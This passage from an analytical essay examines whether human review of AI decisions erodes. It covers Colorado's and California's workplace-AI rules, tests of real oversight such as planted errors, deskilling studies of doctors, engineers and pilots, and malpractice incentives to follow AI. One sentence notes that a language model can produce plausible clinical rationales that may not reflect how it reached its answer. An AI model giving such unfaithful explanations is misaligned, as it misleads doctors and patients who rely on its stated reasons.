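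Lawmakers weakened this part of the bill before it became law. An earlier version, summarised in the California Legislature's *SB 947*, required an independent investigation even if a system's output only assisted the decision. By June 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill required one only if the employer relied primarily on the output. The signed law requires no investigation. The June version also covered independent contractors, but the signed law protects employees, so it may not help app drivers whom a company treats as self-employed.

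The burden of proof is the law's strongest feature. Once someone shows that an employer used a system in a disciplinary case, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. But employers only have to tell workers about a system if they primarily relied on it. If an employer thinks it did not, the worker may never learn that there was anything to challenge. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though a court can add punitive damages and legal fees.

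### Colorado's presumption

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, became law in May 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027. It drops the duties to take reasonable care, run risk-management programmes and assess impacts, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026) explains. It keeps disclosure duties and lets people who receive an adverse decision ask for "meaningful human review", according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

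These duties apply only if the software materially influenced the decision, which gives employers a reason to say that it didn't. The state's attorney general responded by adopting rules in November 2026. If software produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process", the law presumes that the software influenced the outcome (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*).

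In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. If the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list, the employer has nothing to rebut it with. Useful evidence would show that the manager independently analyzed substantial other information, had the time, relevant expertise or authority to conduct their own review, or made a decision that went against the software.

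According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, an August draft applied the presumption only if the output also matched the final outcome, a condition that favored employers. In the adopted wording that Staney quotes, seeing the output is enough to trigger the presumption, and disagreement with it counts as rebuttal evidence. The experiments support that change because a suggestion on the screen can sway reviewers who believe they made up their own minds.

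According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the same draft let employers rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had recorded a judgment before seeing the output. Unlike most laws, a provision like this gives companies a reason to undo the second step of the ratchet.

The presumption still has gaps. Colorado's statute exempts software that only summarises or organises information for a human, as long as it produces no score, recommendation or similar inference that influences the decision. A language model's summary of a CV can steer a recruiter by leaving out the candidate's best job, and it would be hard to show that the omission was an inference. An employer can also accept that the law applies and let the software decide. It must then explain the software's role to rejected applicants within 30 days and offer them a human review in which AI "may not assist", but only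 those who ask get the review.

Business groups think the presumption goes too far. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) urged the state to narrow it to the statutory standard in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, and complained that officials had published no estimate of the rules' cost. The rules may have little effect at first. Staney reported in December that they were not yet final, that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that enforcement was on hold until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

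### How to tell whether a review is real

Review time is the easiest thing to measure. Nobody can study a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so a very short average is good evidence that reviewers aren't properly examining the claims. A long average is much weaker evidence of careful review, because staff can leave a file open while they do something else, and an employer can disable the approve button for two minutes. Comparing how long reviewers spend on difficult and easy files is more informative.

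Override rates alone can't distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones, and they are easy to manipulate. A manager who needs evidence of disagreement can ask staff to reverse a few low-stakes recommendations, or leave some obvious mistakes in the software for them to find. Colorado's list of rebuttal evidence gives employers a motive to do this.

A company can give reviewers full authority to overrule the software and then set a target that discourages them from using it, as naviHealth reportedly did, so the authority may mean nothing in practice. Rather than rely on job descriptions, an inspector would learn more from what happened to the people who disagreed with the software most last year, including whether they kept their jobs and whether managers audited their files more than other people's. The EU's Platform Work Directive forbids companies to punish overseers for overruling the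 software, but it is difficult to prove that a heavier caseload or a missed promotion was punishment.

A more direct test is to plant errors. Airport security managers do this by inserting weapons into the X-ray images of ordinary bags and recording how many the screeners catch. A benefits agency could give caseworkers files with deliberately wrong recommendations and stop the resulting decision letters before they go out.

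Planted errors would help show whether the caseworker who changes 2 refusals in 1,000 is missing mistakes. If that caseworker catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the software probably made only two or three real mistakes in those 1,000 cases. If the caseworker catches only 2 of the 50, it probably made about 50, and nearly all of them went out uncorrected. This calculation works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. An employer who wants a good result can plant absurd errors or let staff know which week the test will run. Even an honest tester can plant only the kinds of error that someone has thought of. The test should also count how often reviewers reverse correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

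An agency can also withhold the software's recommendation from caseworkers in a random sample of files. Suppose caseworkers reach the same answer as the software in 85 per cent of files where they can't see its recommendation, and in 99 per cent of files where they can. Seeing the recommendation changes the result in about 14 files in 100. Those changes may be improvements, so someone still has to check which answers were right. Staff may also take more care over files that arrive without a recommendation, which would make their usual judgment look better than it is. Caseworkers have to review each sampled file in full, but this gives them regular practice at deciding without help.

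## Whether human deciders lose the skill to decide

A caseworker who spends years signing letters that software drafted gets little practice at deciding. The fifth premise of the erosion argument is that unused skill decays until the person can no longer decide unaided.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this problem, is about industrial plants where computers have taken over routine control and people remain to watch the computers and step in if something goes wrong.

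Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then faces rare, difficult moments without the everyday work that used to prepare people for them. Someone who runs a plant by hand every day can change its output with a few smooth adjustments. After a long spell of only watching, the same person may over-correct and make the output swing back and forth. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual after their skill has declined. They lose knowledge of the process too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens.

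Skill can fade in a person who once had it, and trainees may never acquire it. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never have run a plant by hand. Attention can also lapse in someone whose skill is intact. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

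### How many hard cases are left

Suppose 20 caseworkers at a benefits office each decide 1,000 files a year, of which 40 are hard. Software then takes over 95 per cent of the files. The practice that remains depends on which files the software takes and how many staff the office keeps:

| Arrangement | Files per caseworker per year | Hard files among them |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1,000 | 40 |
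| Software takes easy and hard files alike, and all 20 staff stay | 50 | 2 |
| Software passes on every hard file, and all 20 staff stay | 50 | 40 |
| Software takes easy and hard files alike, and one caseworker stays | 1,000 | 40 |

In the second row, a caseworker meets a hard file about once every six months. The third row looks much better, but it has only 10 easy files, and people learn from easy files what a normal one looks like. Bainbridge thought taking away the easy parts of a job could make the difficult parts harder. The arrangement also relies on software to identify the hard files, and the software may make its worst mistakes on files it wrongly classes as easy.

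The last row is probably the most realistic, because offices often buy the software to save on staff. The remaining caseworker gets as much practice as before and needn't get worse at deciding, but the office can no longer handle its files without the software. If the software fails, that one person can decide only 1,000 of the 20,000 files a year.

Trainees suffer most. If a newcomer needs 300 files to become competent, training that used to take less than four months takes six years at 50 files a year.

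### Two studies of colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Two teams have measured how well doctors find adenomas without AI after a period of using it. The teams got different results, although the Oslo researcher Yuichi Mori belonged to both.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues had doctors at three Norwegian clinics work without AI, then with it, then without it again.

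| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all very experienced | 13, of whom 7 were inexperienced |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, of which 1,739 used AI |
| Comparison | Three months before AI arrived, against AI-free days in the three months after | Before AI, against after its removal |
| Measure | Share of procedures that found an adenoma | Share that found a polyp of at least 5 mm |
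| Result without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |

The Polish drop is large for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After AI arrived, they examined 648 patients without it, and at their earlier rate they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of them. A larger share of the later patients were men, who have adenomas more often, so that change cannot explain the fall. But the study had no comparison group of centres without AI, and something else may have changed that winter. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study does not report how long the doctors spent looking, which could greatly affect how much they found. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure barely changed, so most of the growths the doctors missed may have been less dangerous ones.

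The Norwegian study is bigger, but only part of it tests the Polish finding. Its six experienced doctors are the most similar to the Polish ones, and they performed 2,120 colonoscopies without AI. Their detection rate went from 28.3 to 27.2 per cent, and the margin of error allows for a true fall of about 5 percentage points. A loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is quite possible. Pedersen and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a 5-point gain from using AI, not a modest loss afterwards. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. Because of the 5 mm cut-off, the doctors could also have missed more tiny growths without affecting the result.

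The timing may explain much of the disagreement. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

The Polish result looks more like lapsed attention than forgotten skill, because people are unlikely to forget in three months what they have practised for decades. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes moved less far across the screen when AI was marking it. But a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection after AI arrived. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls its results reassuring, though doctors might have improved over that time anyway.

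*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, classifies the Polish finding as a signal, not a demonstrated effect. That seems right. Together, the two studies support the claim that some experts who have AI on some days do worse on the days without it. Neither shows that experts permanently lose the ability to work alone, which premise 5 requires.

### Trials with engineers and online volunteers

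The evidence about people who are still learning is stronger, because it includes randomised trials. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, report one from the AI company Anthropic. They gave 52 software engineers two tasks that required a programming library none of them had used. Half could consult an AI assistant able to write the whole solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

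The engineers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those without it, and were not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs to supervise AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the engineers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

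How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The four who handed over all the coding averaged 39 per cent, while the seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65. These groups are tiny, and because the engineers chose their own approach, the second group may have been keener to learn. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Many programmers now work with AI agents, and Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with these because they need less thought from the user.

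*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three online experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants could use GPT-5 to solve problems until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the final fraction problems, against 74 per cent for people who never had it. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by asking it for the answers. The second experiment screened people before AI was available, and the gap was smaller, at 71 against 77 per cent. In the third, which tested reading comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent.

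Participants who had used AI also gave up more often. They skipped 8 per cent of the final reading problems, compared with 1 per cent for those who had not used it. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. People in that experiment who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst. Those who asked for hints did about as well as people who never had AI, though again they had chosen to do this rather than being assigned to it.

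People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, and participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so Liu and colleagues probably measured willingness to make an effort more than ability. That willingness still matters when a caseworker has to decide one file alone after deciding 50 with AI help, but the study isn't evidence that the caseworker has lost the skill.

Both trials were also short. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that records of AI use show which tasks people do with AI, but not whether they are getting better at doing them alone. Nobody can yet tell from such records whether a generation of workers is failing to learn its trade.

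### Pilots and accountants after years of automation

People have used older kinds of automation for longer. In 2018, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published a study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, when the accountants lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is closer to what premise 5 describes than anything in the colonoscopy studies.

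Pilots keep some skills much better than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. They steered fairly well by hand. With the autopilot and its guidance off, they went off course on only one of 48 assigned courses during arrival.

The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 avoided every significant error. When the researchers made all the airspeed readings false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and half set it off at least four times. They reported that their minds were on something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time when the computer was navigating, and 5 per cent when they had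 to do it themselves. Those whose minds wandered most made the most navigation errors. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost.

Other researchers found that hand flying suffers too. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a test of 126 airline pilots, found that long-haul crews, who make only a few flights a month, flew a manual approach less precisely than short-haul crews. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, so their result conflicts with this one less than it seems to. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen had 30 airline pilots fly basic manoeuvres on instruments, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's licence.

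Most reserved decisions are more like navigation and fault-finding than steering. A benefits officer has to keep track of a case, notice that something doesn't fit and work out why. Casner's pilots had kept these skills least well.

### Remedies and their costs

Mori told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". The proposed remedies differ in which of the three losses they address.

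**Sessions without AI** are the most obvious remedy for fading skill. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. The finding about pilots' recent practice supports this recommendation, but the Polish doctors had AI-free days and did worse on them. Such sessions may preserve skill without keeping people attentive.

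Practising without AI can also harm the patients involved. In a pooled analysis of 44 trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients with AI and 36.7 per cent without. If a clinic did one colonoscopy in ten without AI, it would miss adenomas in about 8 more patients per 1,000. A smaller set of trials implies that it would miss advanced growths in about one more patient per 1,000. At clinics where AI makes no difference to experienced doctors' results, as in Norway, practising without it would not cause this harm.

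Airlines have had the same remedy for years but use it unevenly. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the EU's aviation safety regulator, EASA, encourages airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand but does not require it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of 23 airlines, in which respondents said that pilots avoid flying by hand because flight-data monitoring might flag their deviations, and that the least experienced pilots practise least. A caseworker whose manager audits only decisions that depart from the software's recommendations has a similar reason to avoid practising without it.

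**Simulators** let people practise without putting patients or passengers at risk. Bainbridge recommended them where operators could not spend part of each shift in control, but warned that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. In Casner's study, pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures. A good flight simulator is expensive, but an agency that makes decisions from files can build a crude one from closed cases. The agency needs cases whose right answers are now known, and these are scarce for some decisions.

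**Protected training cases** are those a trainee must decide before seeing any AI output. They are the only remedy here aimed mainly at skill that people never acquire. The trials with engineers and online volunteers support them indirectly, since the people who did the work themselves learned more or kept trying longer. Trainees are slow and make mistakes, so an experienced person has to check their work. An employer who pays for this training may lose the trainee to a competitor who doesn't, so a professional body or regulator has a reason to require it. Protected cases help only if people still enter the profession, and some forecasters expect fewer doctors to train in specialties that AI takes over.

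**Recertification** detects lost skill but does not restore it. American pilots lose the right to fly on instruments if they go more than six months without practice. Gillen's result suggests that a professional can hold a licence and still fall below its standard, so the test has to be done without the automation and include unfamiliar cases. The main drawback is that the agency has to act when people fail. If it finds that half its reviewers can't decide alone, it must retrain them or stop relying on their signatures, so it may prefer not to run the test.

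Keeping human reviewers skilled does not get cheaper as AI improves. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. By the same reasoning, an agency would have to spend the most on training its reviewers when they seemed least necessary.

### If the machine is always available

Many drivers who rely on satellite navigation have become worse at finding their way, and few of them mind. If AI decides better and is always available, it might not matter that people can no longer decide without it.

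But machines do stop working. EASA notes that pilots must fly by hand when the automation fails, and sometimes when an aircraft takes off with its autopilot out of order. The risk of failure is a strong reason to preserve human skill where decisions can't wait, as in an aircraft or an operating theatre. It is a much weaker reason in a benefits office, which can usually hold its files until the system is working again or pay for a second system.

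Sometimes people remove an automated system on purpose. Poland scrapped its profiling of the unemployed after a court ruling, and Zhou's hospital stopped using an AI system for colonoscopy after a three-month trial showed no benefit. Both could go back because people still knew how to do the work. If nobody could do the work after 20 years of automation, a court that found a system unlawful might hesitate to have it switched off. The agency might then have to choose between breaking the law and buying another system.

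The need to handle novel cases is a weaker reason to preserve human skill. A person who no longer handles ordinary cases is poorly prepared for a novel one, as the pilots with false airspeed readings showed. If AI also becomes better at novel cases, we lose little by leaving those to it too.

People also need skill to judge the machine. Bainbridge saw a contradiction in installing a computer because it decides better than the operator and then asking the operator to check its decisions, and called this "an impossible task". But people can check some decisions by their outcomes, even if they lack the skill to make them. An auditor who could never pick good borrowers can still count how many of the software's borrowers repaid. This lets a bank check its software without keeping skilled lenders, provided it also studies some of the applicants the software would refuse.

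No count shows whether a manager was right to forgive a courier who was late because a child was ill. Someone can tell whether the software handles these cases well only if they can work through one and reach their own view. A company that wants a real check on such decisions therefore has to keep some people making them without help, even if the software is usually better.

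## How liability pushes professionals to follow the machine

A doctor who can still read a scan unaided may follow the machine anyway, because overruling it could mean losing a lawsuit. The sixth premise of the erosion argument is that liability, markets and military rivals penalise people who hold back from using AI. Liability matters most in professions whose clients can sue over a mistake, and most research on it is about doctors.

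### How courts make a new tool compulsory

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and injured them as a result. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances, so a bad outcome alone does not prove negligence. When a new tool appears, courts have to decide whether a reasonable doctor would have used it.

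In the classic American case on this question, the tugboats *Montrose* and *T. J. Hooper* were towing coal barges up the east coast of the United States in March 1928 when a gale rose, and each lost a barge. Radio forecasts would have warned them to shelter at the Delaware Breakwater, which they had passed in fair weather, but neither tug had a working radio. According to an extract from the ruling on Whitney's economics course page, the only sets on board were broken and belonged to the men rather than the company.

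In *The T. J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) held the owner of tugs without working radios liable, even though only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with them. Hand reasoned that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, so a trade cannot set its own standard. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it gave the barges under tow a lot of protection.

Hand later expressed this kind of reasoning as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

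B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent and L the loss if the accident happens. Suppose an AI reading of a scan costs $10 and prevents one missed cancer in every 2,000 scans. Leaving it out is then negligent if a missed cancer does more than $20,000 worth of harm, which it nearly always does.

Doctors used to have more protection from liability than tugboat owners. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) recounts that American courts long compared doctors only with others in similar communities and accepted common practice as a defence. Both protections have weakened, and by 2009 almost half the states had moved to a standard of reasonable care. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, revised its malpractice standard. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal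 Standard for Medical Malpractice*, explain that the revision lets juries override customary practice in some cases, but expect many courts to keep relying heavily on custom for now.

Some medical tools quickly became compulsory. Courts required X-rays for suspected fractures soon after the technology arrived. The automated defibrillator became standard for first responders in 1988, about ten years after the first articles on its clinical use. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington found eye doctors negligent for not giving a cheap glaucoma test to a patient under 40, although their profession didn't routinely test people that young. No other court followed that ruling directly.

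Liability can also push doctors towards a machine even if the first premise of the erosion argument is false and the machine is no better than they are. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of the baby's heartbeat during labour would halve deaths and cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined this, but Froomkin and colleagues report that juries kept finding against doctors who had not used the monitors.

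### From better diagnosis to machine-only diagnosis

Froomkin and colleagues assume that AI will one day diagnose some condition with clearly fewer errors than doctors make. Clinics could use it easily, since they can send a scan to a computer anywhere. A hospital that still relied on unaided doctors would then, like the tugs' owner, have passed up a cheap device that reduces harm. If a doctor and a machine together do better than the machine alone, the standard of care will require both, but only until the machine alone does as well as the pair.

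Once that happens, a doctor who overrules the machine takes what the article calls "a terrible malpractice risk". If the doctor is wrong, the patient's lawyer can tell the jury that the doctor ignored the right answer from a more accurate machine.

To limit their own losses, hospitals and insurers will then require the use of AI. At first this will cost more, because they will pay for the machine as well as the doctors. To save money, they will then employ fewer doctors, who will have time for only a basic check of each scan but will remain liable for whatever they miss. Froomkin and colleagues borrow the phrase "crumple zone" for this position, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. They expect that the doctors will rebel, that the cost of insuring them will use up much of the savings, or that hospitals will remove them from diagnosis.

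Fewer students will then choose the specialty, though the evidence in 2019 was mixed. Many students at 17 Canadian medical schools said fear of AI discouraged them from radiology, but in the United States the share of applicants choosing diagnostic radiology was the highest since 2010.

With few specialists left, the data needed to correct the machine becomes scarce. AI of this kind learns from scans that experts have labelled. If someone invents a sharper scanner, developers will need newly labelled images and may find nobody qualified to label them. The danger is greater if AI also chooses treatments. If it gives everyone with the same symptoms the same drug, no hospital will have records of how similar patients do on a different one, so a mediocre treatment could continue for years without anyone noticing.

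This last step is the weakest, because experts' opinions are not the only source of labels. Breast screening programmes record cancers that appear after a clear scan, and developers can train AI on those records. Froomkin and colleagues accept that real outcomes can replace expert labels, but point out that the outcomes can take years to arrive. Hospitals could also vary treatments deliberately in trials.

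The step about insurers was a prediction in 2019. Insurers could speed the process up by charging clinics more if they don't use AI, or slow it down by refusing to cover losses caused by AI.

Froomkin and colleagues want to change the standard of care so that a diagnosis counts as competent only if a physician has taken a meaningful part in it. A hospital that let the machine diagnose alone would then be negligent. They admit that this would be expensive, because the hospital would save nothing on doctors. It could also give today's patients slightly worse diagnoses for the sake of later ones. And a doctor who disagreed with the machine would still risk liability, so the safest course would be to agree every time. They call for further rules to deal with this.

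### The doctor's calculation

A doctor's legal risk depends on how likely the patient is to come to harm and how likely a harmed patient is to win in court, as Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, point out. Suppose the AI recommends one treatment and the doctor prefers another. One of them is right, and the wrong one will harm the patient. Let p be the probability that the AI is right. Let f be the chance that a harmed patient wins if the doctor followed the AI, and d the chance that they win if the doctor departed from it. Then

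risk from following = (1 − p) × f

risk from departing = p × d

and following is legally safer whenever

p > f / (f + d)

If f is 0.3 and d is 0.7, following the AI lowers the doctor's risk of losing a lawsuit whenever the AI is more than 30 per cent likely to be right, but it lowers the patient's risk of harm only when the AI is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. Between 30 and 50 per cent, the doctor's interests conflict with the patient's. If a doctor thinks the AI has a 40 per cent chance of being right, following it cuts the doctor's risk of losing a lawsuit from 28 per cent to 18 per cent and raises the patient's risk of harm from 40 per cent to 60 per cent.

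Errors are rarely equally harmful, so a fuller version includes the damage they do. If wrongly following the AI does damage F and wrongly departing from it does damage D, following is legally safer when

p / (1 − p) > (f / d) × (F / D)

Without the term f / d, this rule would serve the patient best. Liability therefore multiplies the odds that the AI must reach by f / d, which is 3/7 with the numbers above.

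Suppose the AI flags a possible bleed in the brain that the doctor cannot see, and missing a real bleed is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary follow-up scan. The patient should have the follow-up scan if the chance of a bleed is above about 5 per cent. But the doctor is legally safer ordering it once the chance is above about 2 per cent, so some patients will have scans that do them more harm than good. If the AI instead finds no bleed on a scan that worries the doctor, the patient should go home without further tests only if the AI is at least 95 per cent likely to be right. Because the doctor can cite the AI's answer in their defence, they are legally safer sending the patient home once the AI is about 90 per cent likely to be right.

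If f and d are equal, the law doesn't push doctors either way, and if f is larger, it pushes them away from the machine. Premise 6 therefore holds only if f is smaller than d.

### What mock jurors decide

Nobody can yet estimate these chances from court records. Most malpractice claims settle privately, and the rest take years. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) say there are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Researchers have therefore turned to mock jurors.

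Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In a case where the radiologist missed a brain bleed, 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned. The share was half when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had spotted it and the radiologist had disagreed.

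Putting 0.5 and 0.75 into the formula gives a threshold of 40 per cent, so liability still pushes the radiologist to follow the machine, but less strongly than in the invented example. This is only a rough guide, because the patient's injury in both versions of the experiment came from a missed bleed, and neither version included a radiologist who followed a false alarm.

Jurors were more lenient when they were told how often the AI wrongly clears a scan. The share siding against a radiologist who had agreed with the AI fell from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, says that error rates also make people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict the AI. Telling juries the error rate therefore protects doctors in both cases, but it reduces the pressure to follow the AI only if it lowers the chance that jurors side against a doctor who contradicted it (d) by a larger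 proportion than the chance that they side against one who followed it (f).

In a follow-up experiment from March 2026, mock jurors were less likely to fault a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 jurors considered a bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had rejected. Nearly 75 per cent found a breach of duty if the radiologist had looked at the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 per cent if the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Reading the scan first also protects the radiologist's judgment from automation bias, so a hospital could reduce the bias and the legal risk with the same change, although reading would take longer. According to AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, nobody knows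 whether a double reading would also help a radiologist if the AI had missed the problem.

Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, thinks the consequences of disagreeing with the AI are now so serious that radiologists have an incentive not to do it. Patients then face anxiety and extra tests.

Tobia and colleagues tested treatment instead of diagnosis. In 2020, they asked American adults about a doctor whose hospital routinely used AI to recommend chemotherapy doses for ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with American and German adults, and added German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical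 experts whom they appoint themselves. Their average ratings were as follows:

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

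For any given dose, participants judged a doctor more reasonable with the AI's support than without it. In 2020 that support raised American participants' ratings by 1.22 points for either dose, but in 2023 it raised them by only 0.42. The effect shrank by about two-thirds, perhaps because people had become more sceptical of AI or because the two samples differed.

A doctor has the most freedom when the AI recommends the unusual dose. Participants in all three of the later groups rated accepting that advice about as reasonable as rejecting it. Rejecting a recommendation of standard care was riskier, because it left the doctor with neither the AI nor common practice for support. Both experiments used a single invented case and reported average ratings rather than verdicts. The participants also heard no opposing expert witnesses, who might have changed their minds.

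Doctors may not feel as much pressure as the experiments suggest. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study of chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service, found that some radiologists were slightly wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. They knew the patient's history and earlier scans, while the software analysed only one image. Patients in the study expected people to become less forgiving of errors as trust in the software grew.

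### When doctors may, must or must not rely on AI

Tobia and colleagues found in experiments that rejecting a machine's advice to give an unusual treatment made doctors no safer from liability. Their paper was partly a reply to Price, Gerke and Cohen, who warned in 2019 that a doctor who follows such advice departs from standard care and invites a lawsuit. The experiments give that warning little support.

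Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, uses English law to make a stronger case against Froomkin's conclusion. In England, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did and that opinion has a logical basis. Berz argues that AI's greater accuracy alone should not create a duty to use it.

On this view, doctors *may* use AI if regulators have approved it and the patient has given informed consent. They *must* normally use it once a body such as NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments, has endorsed it and they have enough information about how its developers tested it and where it fails. They could still decline to use it for a good reason, such as a patient of a kind it was not designed for, but not out of general unease. They have a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if they can also understand,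 in clinical terms, what led to it.

A doctor must not rely on AI outside its intended use, or accept its answer without checking it when the patient's symptoms or test results contradict it. If a mistake could be fatal and the AI gives no reason for its answer, the doctor may have to investigate further before acting on it.

Berz's main reason is that a court judges one doctor's treatment of one patient. AI that beats the average doctor may not beat the doctor in the case, and it may do worse for patients with rare conditions or from groups its training data left out. The first objection weakens as AI overtakes the best specialists, but the second lasts longer. Hospitals can, however, measure how well AI does for each group, and doctors also do better with some patients than others.

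The requirement for understandable reasons may also be easy to meet. Berz's article does not cover generative AI, and a language model can write a plausible clinical rationale for almost any answer, whether or not the rationale reflects how it reached that answer.

Berz and Froomkin disagree less than they seem to. Once NICE endorses a tool, a doctor who follows it has a ready defence, while one who departs from it has to explain why. An employer creates the same imbalance by asking staff to give reasons only when they disagree with a score. Berz expects ordinary professional custom to replace formal endorsement eventually. The main difference is that a public body would decide when the pressure to follow the tool begins, and could delay it until it had checked the tool.

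Berz's proposals on evidence could make f larger. English courts sometimes hold missing records against the side that should have kept them, and Berz argues that they could do the same in cases involving AI. A doctor who accepted an output without recording why would then have a weaker case, so following the machine blindly would no longer be the safe choice.

Outside medicine, the law often discourages professionals from following the machine. The Dutch authority fined Uber for leaving decisions to software, and Colorado's rules make it easier for an employer to defend a decision that went against the software's recommendation. A defendant generally cannot sue a judge over a bail ruling. The liability argument for premise 6 is therefore much stronger for hospitals than for courts or personnel departments. Even in medicine, a statute can require a physician to decide.

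### Moving liability to hospitals or developers

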